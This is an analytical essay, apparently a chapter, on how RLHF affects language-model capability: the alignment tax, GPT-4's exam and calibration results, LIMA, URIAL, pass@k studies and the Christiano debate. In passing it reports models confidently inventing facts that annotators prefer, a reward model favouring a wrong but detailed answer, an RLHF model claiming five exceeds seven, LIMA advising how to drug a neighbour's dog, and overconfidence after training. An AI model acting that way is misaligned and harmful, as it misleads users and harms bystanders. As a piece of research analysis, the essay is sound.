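Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more encouraging result a month later. They used seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. They compared accuracy before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks covering exam questions, common sense, story completion and trivia.

RLHF made the small models much worse on the benchmarks. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on the zero-shot versions and stayed about the same on the few-shot versions. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at around 10 billion parameters and called the gains above it "alignment bonuses". They described the improvements as modest and showed the accuracies only in graphs. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was the one benchmark on which RLHF did not help the large models.

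RLHF made the large models better at answering a question without solved examples in the prompt, but it added little when examples made the format clear. An improvement that disappears in this way is better evidence of conversational capability than of task capability. Bai and colleagues had hoped that a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as an ordinary model does with them, but they wrote that they were very far from this. Even on TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a bit less than half of that gap.

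They also tried RLHF on models that had been further trained on Python code. The human feedback contained hardly any programming, but the large models still got better at completing Python functions, whether they had one attempt at each problem or up to 100. However, prompting the original code model with sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples, worked slightly better than RLHF. RLHF also did not help when the prompt contained faulty code, although a helpful assistant should still try to write correct code in that case.

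Two features of the study may have favoured the large models. Anthropic had collected nearly all its feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice questions also listed the answer options, which tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

Size alone can't explain why Anthropic's large models improved, because OpenAI's largest model lost more than its smaller ones on several benchmarks. Before OpenAI added pre-training text, PPO lowered few-shot SQuADv2 scores by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 points at 6 billion and 18 points at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on DROP, QuAC, translation and HellaSwag.

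HellaSwag is the most useful comparison because both companies used it. Anthropic's large models improved on it after RLHF, while OpenAI's largest PPO model got worse. Supervised training on human-written demonstrations may be part of the reason. OpenAI's SFT model had already lost 5 points on few-shot HellaSwag, and Anthropic skipped that step. The size of the reward model may also matter. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, while Anthropic used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. Neither paper reports an experiment that changed only one of these features.

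### Objections to the preference results

The annotators who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues responded that held-out annotators, who had supplied none of that data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But those annotators came through the same companies and also judged responses by OpenAI's criteria. It does count in InstructGPT's favour that OpenAI reversed the order of priorities for the final evaluation, so the model won under a rule it had not been trained to satisfy.

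The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, but those customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This answers the concern well, because customers had designed these prompts to get the best out of GPT-3.

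It is harder to answer the objection that people can prefer a response that is wrong. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT gives a separate figure for the SFT model's invented facts, which makes the problem visible:

| Model | Responses with invented facts on closed-domain tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The figure for InstructGPT differs from the paper's 21%, perhaps because the paper pools models of different sizes. By either figure, InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT model, yet annotators preferred its responses nearly three quarters of the time. So the improvement over GPT-3 on this measure came from supervised training, and reinforcement learning appears to have undone part of it. One reason may be that contractors' demonstrations were mostly very short, and a model that learns to write short responses has fewer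 chances to make things up.

Annotators can also only penalise errors they notice. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked, so the preference results provide the least evidence about difficult technical questions. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT gave a clear, confident explanation of the purpose of a list in a piece of code, but the explanation was not quite correct. GPT-3 replied to the same question with a set of multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of repeated attempts.

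Bai and colleagues found the same weakness in their reward models. In one test on how US presidential elections work, the reward model scored a detailed answer with a factual error far higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. The detailed answer gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, so the answers were unlike the model-written responses in the training data.

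Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's best assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised treating this result with caution. In one exchange from the same project, a researcher asked an RLHF model whether five is greater than seven, and it answered yes. When the researcher objected, the model produced a confused paragraph about relative magnitude that ended by calling five the smaller number, without mentioning that this contradicted its first answer.

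### Later tests on open models

Researchers outside the two companies later looked for an alignment tax in models that anyone can download. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) applied InstructGPT's procedure to OpenLLaMA-3B and extended the work to Mistral-7B. It defined the tax as the drop in performance from the SFT model to the RLHF model on benchmarks that included common-sense questions and translation. This definition isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3 also includes the effect of SFT.

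*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) made the same kind of comparison for PPO models from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for RLHF experiments. The PPO models scored below their SFT baseline on SuperNI, a collection of zero-shot language tasks, and the paper calls the alignment tax severe.

Supervised training can also reduce capability without any reinforcement learning. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), SFT lowered the average few-shot score of GPT-J, an open base model. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had a narrower aim than InstructGPT, which was to train models to rely on documents supplied with the question. It found that SFT lowered scores more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning lowered Vicuna-7B's scores by less than 1% across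 six benchmarks. Both methods noticeably lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, perhaps because a single calculation error is enough to make the answer wrong.

These open models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their capability losses are consistent with what Bai and colleagues found in small models, but they can't explain why OpenAI's largest model got worse under plain PPO while Anthropic's improved.

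## What GPT-4's own results show

In an appendix to the technical report, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training, its term for everything after pre-training, "does not substantially alter base model capability". Post-training also included supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the rule-based safety rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF from theirs.

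The table below is sorted from the largest gain to the largest loss. The last column converts each change into a number of questions, based on the question counts OpenAI lists for each exam elsewhere in its report. AP (Advanced Placement) exams test American high school students on college-level material.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
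| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2% | 71.1% | +4 |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 63.6% | 69.1% | +3 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
| AP World History | 55 | 94.5% | 98.2% | +2 |
| Certified Sommelier | 298 | 83.2% | 86.2% | +9 |
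| GRE Verbal | 40 | 87.5% | 90.0% | +1 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0% | 62.5% | +1 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |
| Introductory Sommelier | 296 | 90.5% | 92.2% | +5 |
| AP Biology | 60 | 98.3% | 96.7% | −1 |
| AP US History | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | −1 |
| SAT Reading | 52 | 92.3% | 90.4% | −1 |
| AP US Government | 55 | 85.5% | 83.6% | −1 |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 98.0% | 96.0% | −2 |
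| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 |
| AP English Language | 45 | 55.6% | 51.1% | −2 |
| AP Environmental Science | 80 | 72.5% | 67.5% | −4 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5% | 66.2% | −5 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3% | 76.7% | −2 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
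| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

### How much of the change is chance?

After RLHF, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The largest changes involved few questions. The 13-point gain on AP Chemistry was eight questions out of 60, and the 13-point loss on AP Microeconomics was four out of 30. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12 was three questions out of 25. The base model's 20% on that exam is the score expected from guessing, since each question has five options.

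A model's score also varies from one run to the next, because OpenAI had the model write an explanation before each answer and sampled the wording partly at random. The technical report contains a second set of scores for the RLHF model, which gives some idea of this variation. On three exams without images, the two sets differ by one question on AP Psychology, one on AP English Language and two on AP English Literature. The base model and the RLHF model differ by two, two and three questions on the same exams.

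Even the RLHF model's eight-question gain on AP Chemistry could be luck. Suppose RLHF made no real difference, but on 20 of the 60 questions one model was right and the other wrong. To gain eight questions, the RLHF model would have to be right on 14 of those 20. Twenty coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time, so a few such splits among 28 exams would be unsurprising. If the models differed on only ten questions, the split would be nine to one and the probability about 2%. OpenAI did not publish the answers to individual questions, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

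The RLHF model may have scored lower than the base model on AP Microeconomics partly because it wasn't given the graphs. Its scores in the table match the ones that OpenAI reports for the version of GPT-4 without image input. With images, the RLHF model got 27 of the 30 questions right, the same as the base model. OpenAI doesn't state whether the base model was given the images. If it was, the table understates how well the RLHF model does relative to the base model on exams with pictures.

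### A loss on medical questions

OpenAI gave every exam equal weight in its average, so the 25 questions of the AMC 12 count as much as the 1,080 of the MKSAP. Across all 3,338 questions, the base model got 2,604 right (78.0%) and the RLHF model 2,597 (77.8%), so weighting every question equally turns the tiny gain into a tiny loss. Compared with the base model, the RLHF model got 34 fewer questions right on the MKSAP, 23 more on the three sommelier exams, and four more on the other 24 exams, which have 1,279 questions in total.

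The loss on the MKSAP is only 3.2 percentage points, but it is harder to dismiss than the larger swings because the exam is so long. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, also found a loss on medical questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They tested the base and released models on multiple-choice questions, including practice material for the United States medical licensing exam, and put the base model's advantage at 3–5%.

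The reported results cover 18 sets of questions. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base model was ahead on all 18, by an average of 3.7 points. With five solved examples, it was ahead on 16, and the average lead was 2.5 points. Some sets overlap, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two tests differed in format, but their difference in subject may matter more. OpenAI's exam prompts let the model reason in writing before answering, while Nori and colleagues had it answer immediately with a single letter, so RLHF might have made immediate answers worse without harming written reasoning. However, the MKSAP score fell even though the model wrote explanations, and a step-by-step prompt did not improve GPT-4's results when Nori and colleagues tried it on a sample licensing exam. Nori and colleagues also adapted their prompt slightly for the released model to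 simulate a conversation, which could explain part of the gap.

On its launch page for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". OpenAI did not explain what the effort involved. It had mixed pre-training text into PPO to recover lost performance in InstructGPT, and may have done something similar for GPT-4. The nearly equal averages show that OpenAI largely avoided an alignment tax on these exams, but they don't show that RLHF preserves capability without such effort.

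### The base model knew what to do

OpenAI put solved questions from a similar exam at the start of each multiple-choice prompt. The technical report includes the prompt for AP Art History, which begins with the heading "ANSWER KEY". Five questions follow, each with its options, an explanation and the correct letter, and then the question the model has to answer. Because a base model continues text, it is likely to continue an answer key by giving an answer.

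This makes the exams a good test of task capability, but they don't test whether the base model would have answered a plain question. According to OpenAI's launch page, it often would not have, because it "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer".

The medical tests controlled the format even more tightly. Even without solved examples, the prompt introduced multiple-choice questions "with answers" and ended with the word "Answer" and an open bracket. Nori and colleagues also raised the probability of the option letters so that the model would produce only valid answers. The base model's lead without solved examples is therefore no evidence that it could handle an ordinary request.

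Many of the exams also had free-response questions. OpenAI gave these to GPT-4 as simple instructions, adding a sample essay where graders would judge the writing. It did not report the base model's scores on these questions because it thought its method of sampling answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. This was reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it left out the part of the exams where conversational capability would have mattered most.

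OpenAI could have tested both capabilities by giving each model the free-response questions twice, once as plain instructions and once after several solved examples. A lead that remained when the models saw solved examples would have suggested a gain in task capability.

Some of GPT-4's best-known scores came from the base model, before RLHF. OpenAI used this model for the report's results on standard benchmarks and gave it solved examples for most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HellaSwag it scored 95.3%, compared with 85.5%. The RLHF model produced the often-quoted bar exam result, in the top 10% of test takers, but the multiple-choice comparison gives little reason to think RLHF supplied the knowledge that the exam required.

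### More truthful, but worse calibrated

GPT-4 improved much more on TruthfulQA than on the exams. In OpenAI's version of the test, the model has to pick the true statement from a set that includes popular falsehoods. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes", contrary to the proverb. But it chose Presley when asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. The correct answer was Perkins.

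OpenAI reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the RLHF model was much better. The system card puts accuracy at around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. The test has 817 questions, so this is a gain of about 245 correct answers, too many to be luck. But the 30 points may not measure the whole effect of RLHF. OpenAI says in a footnote to the system card that it chose to compare two versions of GPT-4 with each other and not with the base model, and the "earlier version" may be one of those two.

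OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. The questions and answers are public, so the data may have included them, in which case the model could have learned some of the answers directly.

Some of the improvement probably also came from GPT-4's own judgements, not just from annotators'. OpenAI describes a procedure in which GPT-4 listed the invented claims in a response, rewrote the response without them and then checked the new version. If GPT-4 found no invented claims in the rewrite, the original and the rewrite became a comparison for the reward model. Otherwise it tried again, up to five times. OpenAI mixed these comparisons into the reward model's data and attributed the higher TruthfulQA accuracy to its measures against invented claims.

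TruthfulQA is also an awkward test of capability. A popular falsehood can be more likely to appear in text than the truth, so a model trained to predict text may select it even when the correct fact was in its training data. RLHF could raise the score by changing which answer the model selects, without teaching it new facts.

The GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated, but post-training reduced its calibration significantly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU by comparing the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct.

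This fits the way RLHF turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the base model gives one option a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the reward favours the answer most likely to be correct, training can push the probability towards 100%. The model still picks the same option and is right 70% of the time, so its exam score doesn't change, but its confidence is far too high. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

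The released GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on the medical licensing questions. Nori and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-4's chosen answers were correct when it gave them an average probability of 96%. At similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was correct only 55% of the time. Both models had gone through RLHF, so the damage to GPT-4's calibration was smaller than the improvement between the two generations, at least on this kind of question.

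### Why annotators preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5

OpenAI's largest test of conversational quality compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and the API. Annotators saw one response from each model, in random order and without the models' names, and judged which was closer to what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. The sampling error is about one percentage point either way.

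The preference is real, but it can't be credited to RLHF because both models had been trained with it. GPT-4 had a better base model, as the benchmark scores show, and people may have preferred its answers because they were more often correct. OpenAI had also used more human feedback for GPT-4, and the test can't separate the effect of the extra feedback from that of the better base model.

OpenAI also filtered out prompts with sensitive or disallowed content, so the 70.2% is almost no evidence about the refusals that OpenAI had worked on for GPT-4. It also removed very short and very common prompts, such as "Hello, ChatGPT!". On the launch page, OpenAI said that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation and showed mainly on complex tasks. If so, the filter may have raised GPT-4's share by removing easy prompts that both models handled well.

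The same difficulty affects OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, where GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. The launch page describes the improvement as 40%, which implies that accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 67%. Fortune (2023) reported that Jakub Pachocki, a leader of the GPT-4 project, attributed part of the gain to the model's size and its larger pre-training dataset.

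### Testing the base model in conversation

Measuring what RLHF did for conversation would require giving the same ordinary requests to GPT-4's base model and the released model. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, came close to this after OpenAI gave them access to the base model. Their paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024), used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

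The researchers prompted the base model with rules for an AI assistant and three solved examples. It averaged 7.96 on the first questions and 5.04 on the follow-up questions, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the released GPT-4.

The four-point gap on follow-up questions probably overstates what the base model lacked, because the three examples contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the follow-up score of the base version of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but that of another small model, Mistral-7B, rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. Zhao and colleagues did not report the same experiment for GPT-4's base model. The judge may also have scored the released model's answers higher because they resembled its own.

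However, the base model in this comparison received examples that an ordinary user would not provide. Zhao and colleagues reported no score for GPT-4's base model without them, which would have been the closest match to someone typing a plain question. The one-point gap on first questions therefore probably understates how much post-training improved GPT-4's handling of unprompted requests.

This test and OpenAI's remark that the base model needed prompt engineering provide some direct evidence that post-training raised GPT-4's conversational capability. Neither separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The evidence for reinforcement learning in particular comes from InstructGPT, where annotators preferred the final model to the SFT model about 73% of the time. It is reasonable to infer that reinforcement learning also improved GPT-4, because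 OpenAI used the same sequence of steps, but a stronger base model might have learned more from the demonstrations alone and left less for reinforcement learning to add. Comparing GPT-4's SFT model with the released version would settle the matter, but OpenAI did not include that comparison in the technical report.

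## Whether the method adds ability or brings out what is already there

GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice exams barely changed after RLHF. That fits the view that feedback elicits abilities, meaning it makes a model reliably use what it learned in pre-training. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version of this view as widely accepted, at least for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which on this view unlocks abilities and does not add new ones. The opposing view is that training on feedback teaches a model to do things it could not do before.

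If feedback only brings out ability the base model already has, the base model should do about as well as the trained model when given a good enough prompt. It should also solve the same problems when given many attempts, because the trained model just produces more often what the base model produces occasionally. If feedback adds ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve with any prompt or number of attempts.

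The test's result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With enough attempts even random typing would produce the answer, so the test is only meaningful when the number of attempts is small enough to run in practice.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also suggests that the distinction between teaching and elicitation is partly a choice of words. The best policy can't produce a response that the starting model would never write, but at InstructGPT's setting of β, the weight on the penalty, a slightly higher reward can turn a very rare response into the usual one.

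### Supervised training on a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the elicitation view its best-known statement, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

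"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Most of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and the researchers wrote 200 in the style of an assistant. Crowdworkers compared the fine-tuned model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

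These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 still won 57% of the comparisons. DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so its loss to LIMA doesn't show what RLHF contributed. The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled because the researchers trained both models from the same LLaMA model, using 52,000 examples for Alpaca, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA. In a further test with a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as much data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, while filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

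A test of conversation supports the hypothesis more directly. LIMA could hold a conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. The test included only ten conversations, but 30 dialogues are too few to have taught the model much about the world, so they more likely taught it what kind of text to write.

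LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Thirteen of its training examples were toxic or malicious requests, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA gave advice on giving the dog Benadryl. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

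### Prompting without any training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make a base model act as an assistant without changing its parameters. They first measured how much SFT and RLHF had changed a model's choice of words. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with both, answered 1,000 prompts, always picking its most likely next token. At every position, the researchers gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had picked.

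The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while most of the factual content was the same. The differences also shrank as an answer went on.

This is less conclusive than it looks, because the base model only had to continue text that the chat model had already written, without having to start an answer or keep it on course. Also, 7.8% of a 250-token answer is still about 20 tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

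The prompting test avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Plain question-and-answer template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
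|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, a prompt did slightly better than the developers' own fine-tuning. Part of the gap it closed was in safety, where the largest model's score rose from 1.50 with the plain template to 4.96 with the prompt.

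Lin and colleagues noticed that people liked the structured, polite answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and wrote the three examples in their prompt to match. They adapted the prompt's instructions from Llama-2-chat's. So a base model could produce the style that people prefer once it had been shown that style, but the researchers knew what to show it partly because OpenAI had already used human feedback to find out.

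High marks for style are also weak evidence that a model can solve hard problems. Lin and colleagues found all the open models weak at coding and mathematics, with or without fine-tuning, and wrote that tuning might still be necessary for those tasks and for agents. With a prompt of this kind, GPT-4's base model came close to the released version on first questions but not on follow-ups.

### Better generalisation, less variety

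*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling on how well models handled prompts unlike those in training and how varied their outputs were. RLHF generalised better than SFT but produced less varied outputs. This suggests that training does more than pick out a style, since the choice of method would otherwise hardly matter.

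The better generalisation is compatible with either view, since a model may have learned something new from the reward or learned to use an old ability in more situations. The loss of variety is what we would expect if the method elicits existing abilities, because a model that has come to favour its best-rated responses has less probability left for the others. This loss does no harm when a question has one right answer, but someone who asks for ten story ideas may get the same idea ten times.

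RLHF may not be the only cause of the loss of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each stage of training and found that supervised and reward-based training affect it differently, depending on whether one looks at next-token predictions or whole outputs. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, adding a reward for varied choices does not always solve the problem.

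### Many attempts at problems with checkable answers

The prediction about many attempts is easiest to test in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers have also used these subjects for a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This training was the main method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and many researchers believed it taught models new ways to reason.

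Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, challenged that belief. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave them no worked examples.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and for problems with pictures, though the starting models there had already been through some fine-tuning.

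A simple case shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its success rate on B to zero. Its average on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but it can no longer solve B in any number of attempts.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved at all. The base model had reasoned correctly in at least one attempt on 24 of 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

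There is less evidence for their further claim that every line of reasoning in the trained model already existed in the base model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. But the researchers checked only two problems to see how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's actual reasoning.

The narrowing was hard to prevent. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's outputs more random, it still solved fewer problems than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty, which ought to keep a model close to its starting point, made the result with 128 attempts much worse. Generating 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 during training helped slightly. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger-scale training would change the outcome.

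SFT can add ability if the examples contain methods that the model would not have found by itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. LIMA's thousand examples contained few such methods. *A Survey of Large Language Models* also reports a warning from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the first author of the PPO paper, that imitating a more capable model may lead a weaker one to make more things up.

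### The replies to Yue and colleagues

Other researchers have since disputed parts of this account. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared which competition problems three related 7-billion-parameter models never solved: a base model, one trained with SFT and one trained with reinforcement learning. It found that both kinds of training change which problems a model can solve, and that neither change is purely a gain or purely a loss. Its results matched those of Yue and colleagues on one point, as the model trained with reinforcement learning left more problems unsolved than the SFT model.

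*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond the limits of its base model. A curriculum orders the training problems, usually from easier to harder, which is a plausible way around those limits. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail on all eight of its responses more than 99% of the time, which leaves nothing to reward. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to one in ten, more than half of the groups of eight will contain a success.

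Researchers also disagree about generalisation. Many had concluded that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the memorising largely to training data that always used the same prompt. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on its decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a related result, that SFT generalises to new problems if its data covered the methods they need. In the same theory, reinforcement learning explores and settles on a balanced spread of answers, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured. The proof concerns a simplified model, so the measurements should probably count for more.

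### What carries over to human feedback

RLHF has the same basic limit, because PPO also trains a model on its own responses. Neither annotators nor a reward model can give a high rating to a solution the model never writes. InstructGPT also had fewer chances to find new solutions than a reasoning model has in a long training run.

The narrowing is harder to apply to human feedback. A reward model may give credit for a clearly explained wrong answer, while a program that checks answers gives none. Most of what OpenAI's customers asked for, such as a story or a list of ideas, has no right answer, so pass@k does not apply.

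Bai and colleagues' Python test is the nearest equivalent with human feedback. Its result was different in that RLHF still helped the large models when they had 100 attempts. But a good prompt helped the original code model slightly more, so the model had the ability before the feedback.

Human feedback also contains information about what a particular group of annotators wants, which a base model can't work out from its training text. A base model may be able to write both a blunt answer and a tactful one, but pre-training doesn't teach it which one OpenAI's contractors would rank higher. In that sense RLHF does add knowledge, though about preferences and not about chemistry or law.

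### Did research on RLHF speed up AI?

Even if RLHF mostly makes existing abilities usable, it can have large effects, because people invest in what they can use. Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have therefore argued that developing RLHF did more harm than good, although many of its developers wanted to make AI safer. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiment, led OpenAI's work on language models and human feedback before leaving in early 2021. Christiano (2023) defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT.

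He argues that the work was beneficial because alignment research has to solve simple problems before hard ones. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few took an interest in how it might fail. Building it let people study those failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

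As for the downsides of RLHF, he argued that it made little difference to what AI companies earned, because imitating good responses worked nearly as well and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that holding it back would have been a poor way to gain time, because people would have underestimated the models for longer and investment would then have arrived all at once.

A critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He worried even more that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google, which he thought would bring in less careful companies and make regulation harder.

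Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good the models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. The critic thought their disagreement probably depended on this last point. In his view, good supervised data would have been much harder to produce, and RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, especially over the kind of offensive remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

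Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano was happy to accept the critic's figure of $10 billion once the critic explained that it was out of a total investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Another commenter thought the investment total was inflated, because four large companies could hardly have found ways to spend $50 billion each in a year. All of these are guesses, and nobody in the exchange estimated the safety benefits in weeks, so agreeing on the delay would not have settled whether the research was worth doing.

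In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, commenters compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as evidence. OpenAI had fine-tuned the earlier model on outputs that reviewers rated highly and trained the later one with PPO. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. The models may have differed in other ways, and the earlier one also learned from human feedback through the reviewers' ratings.

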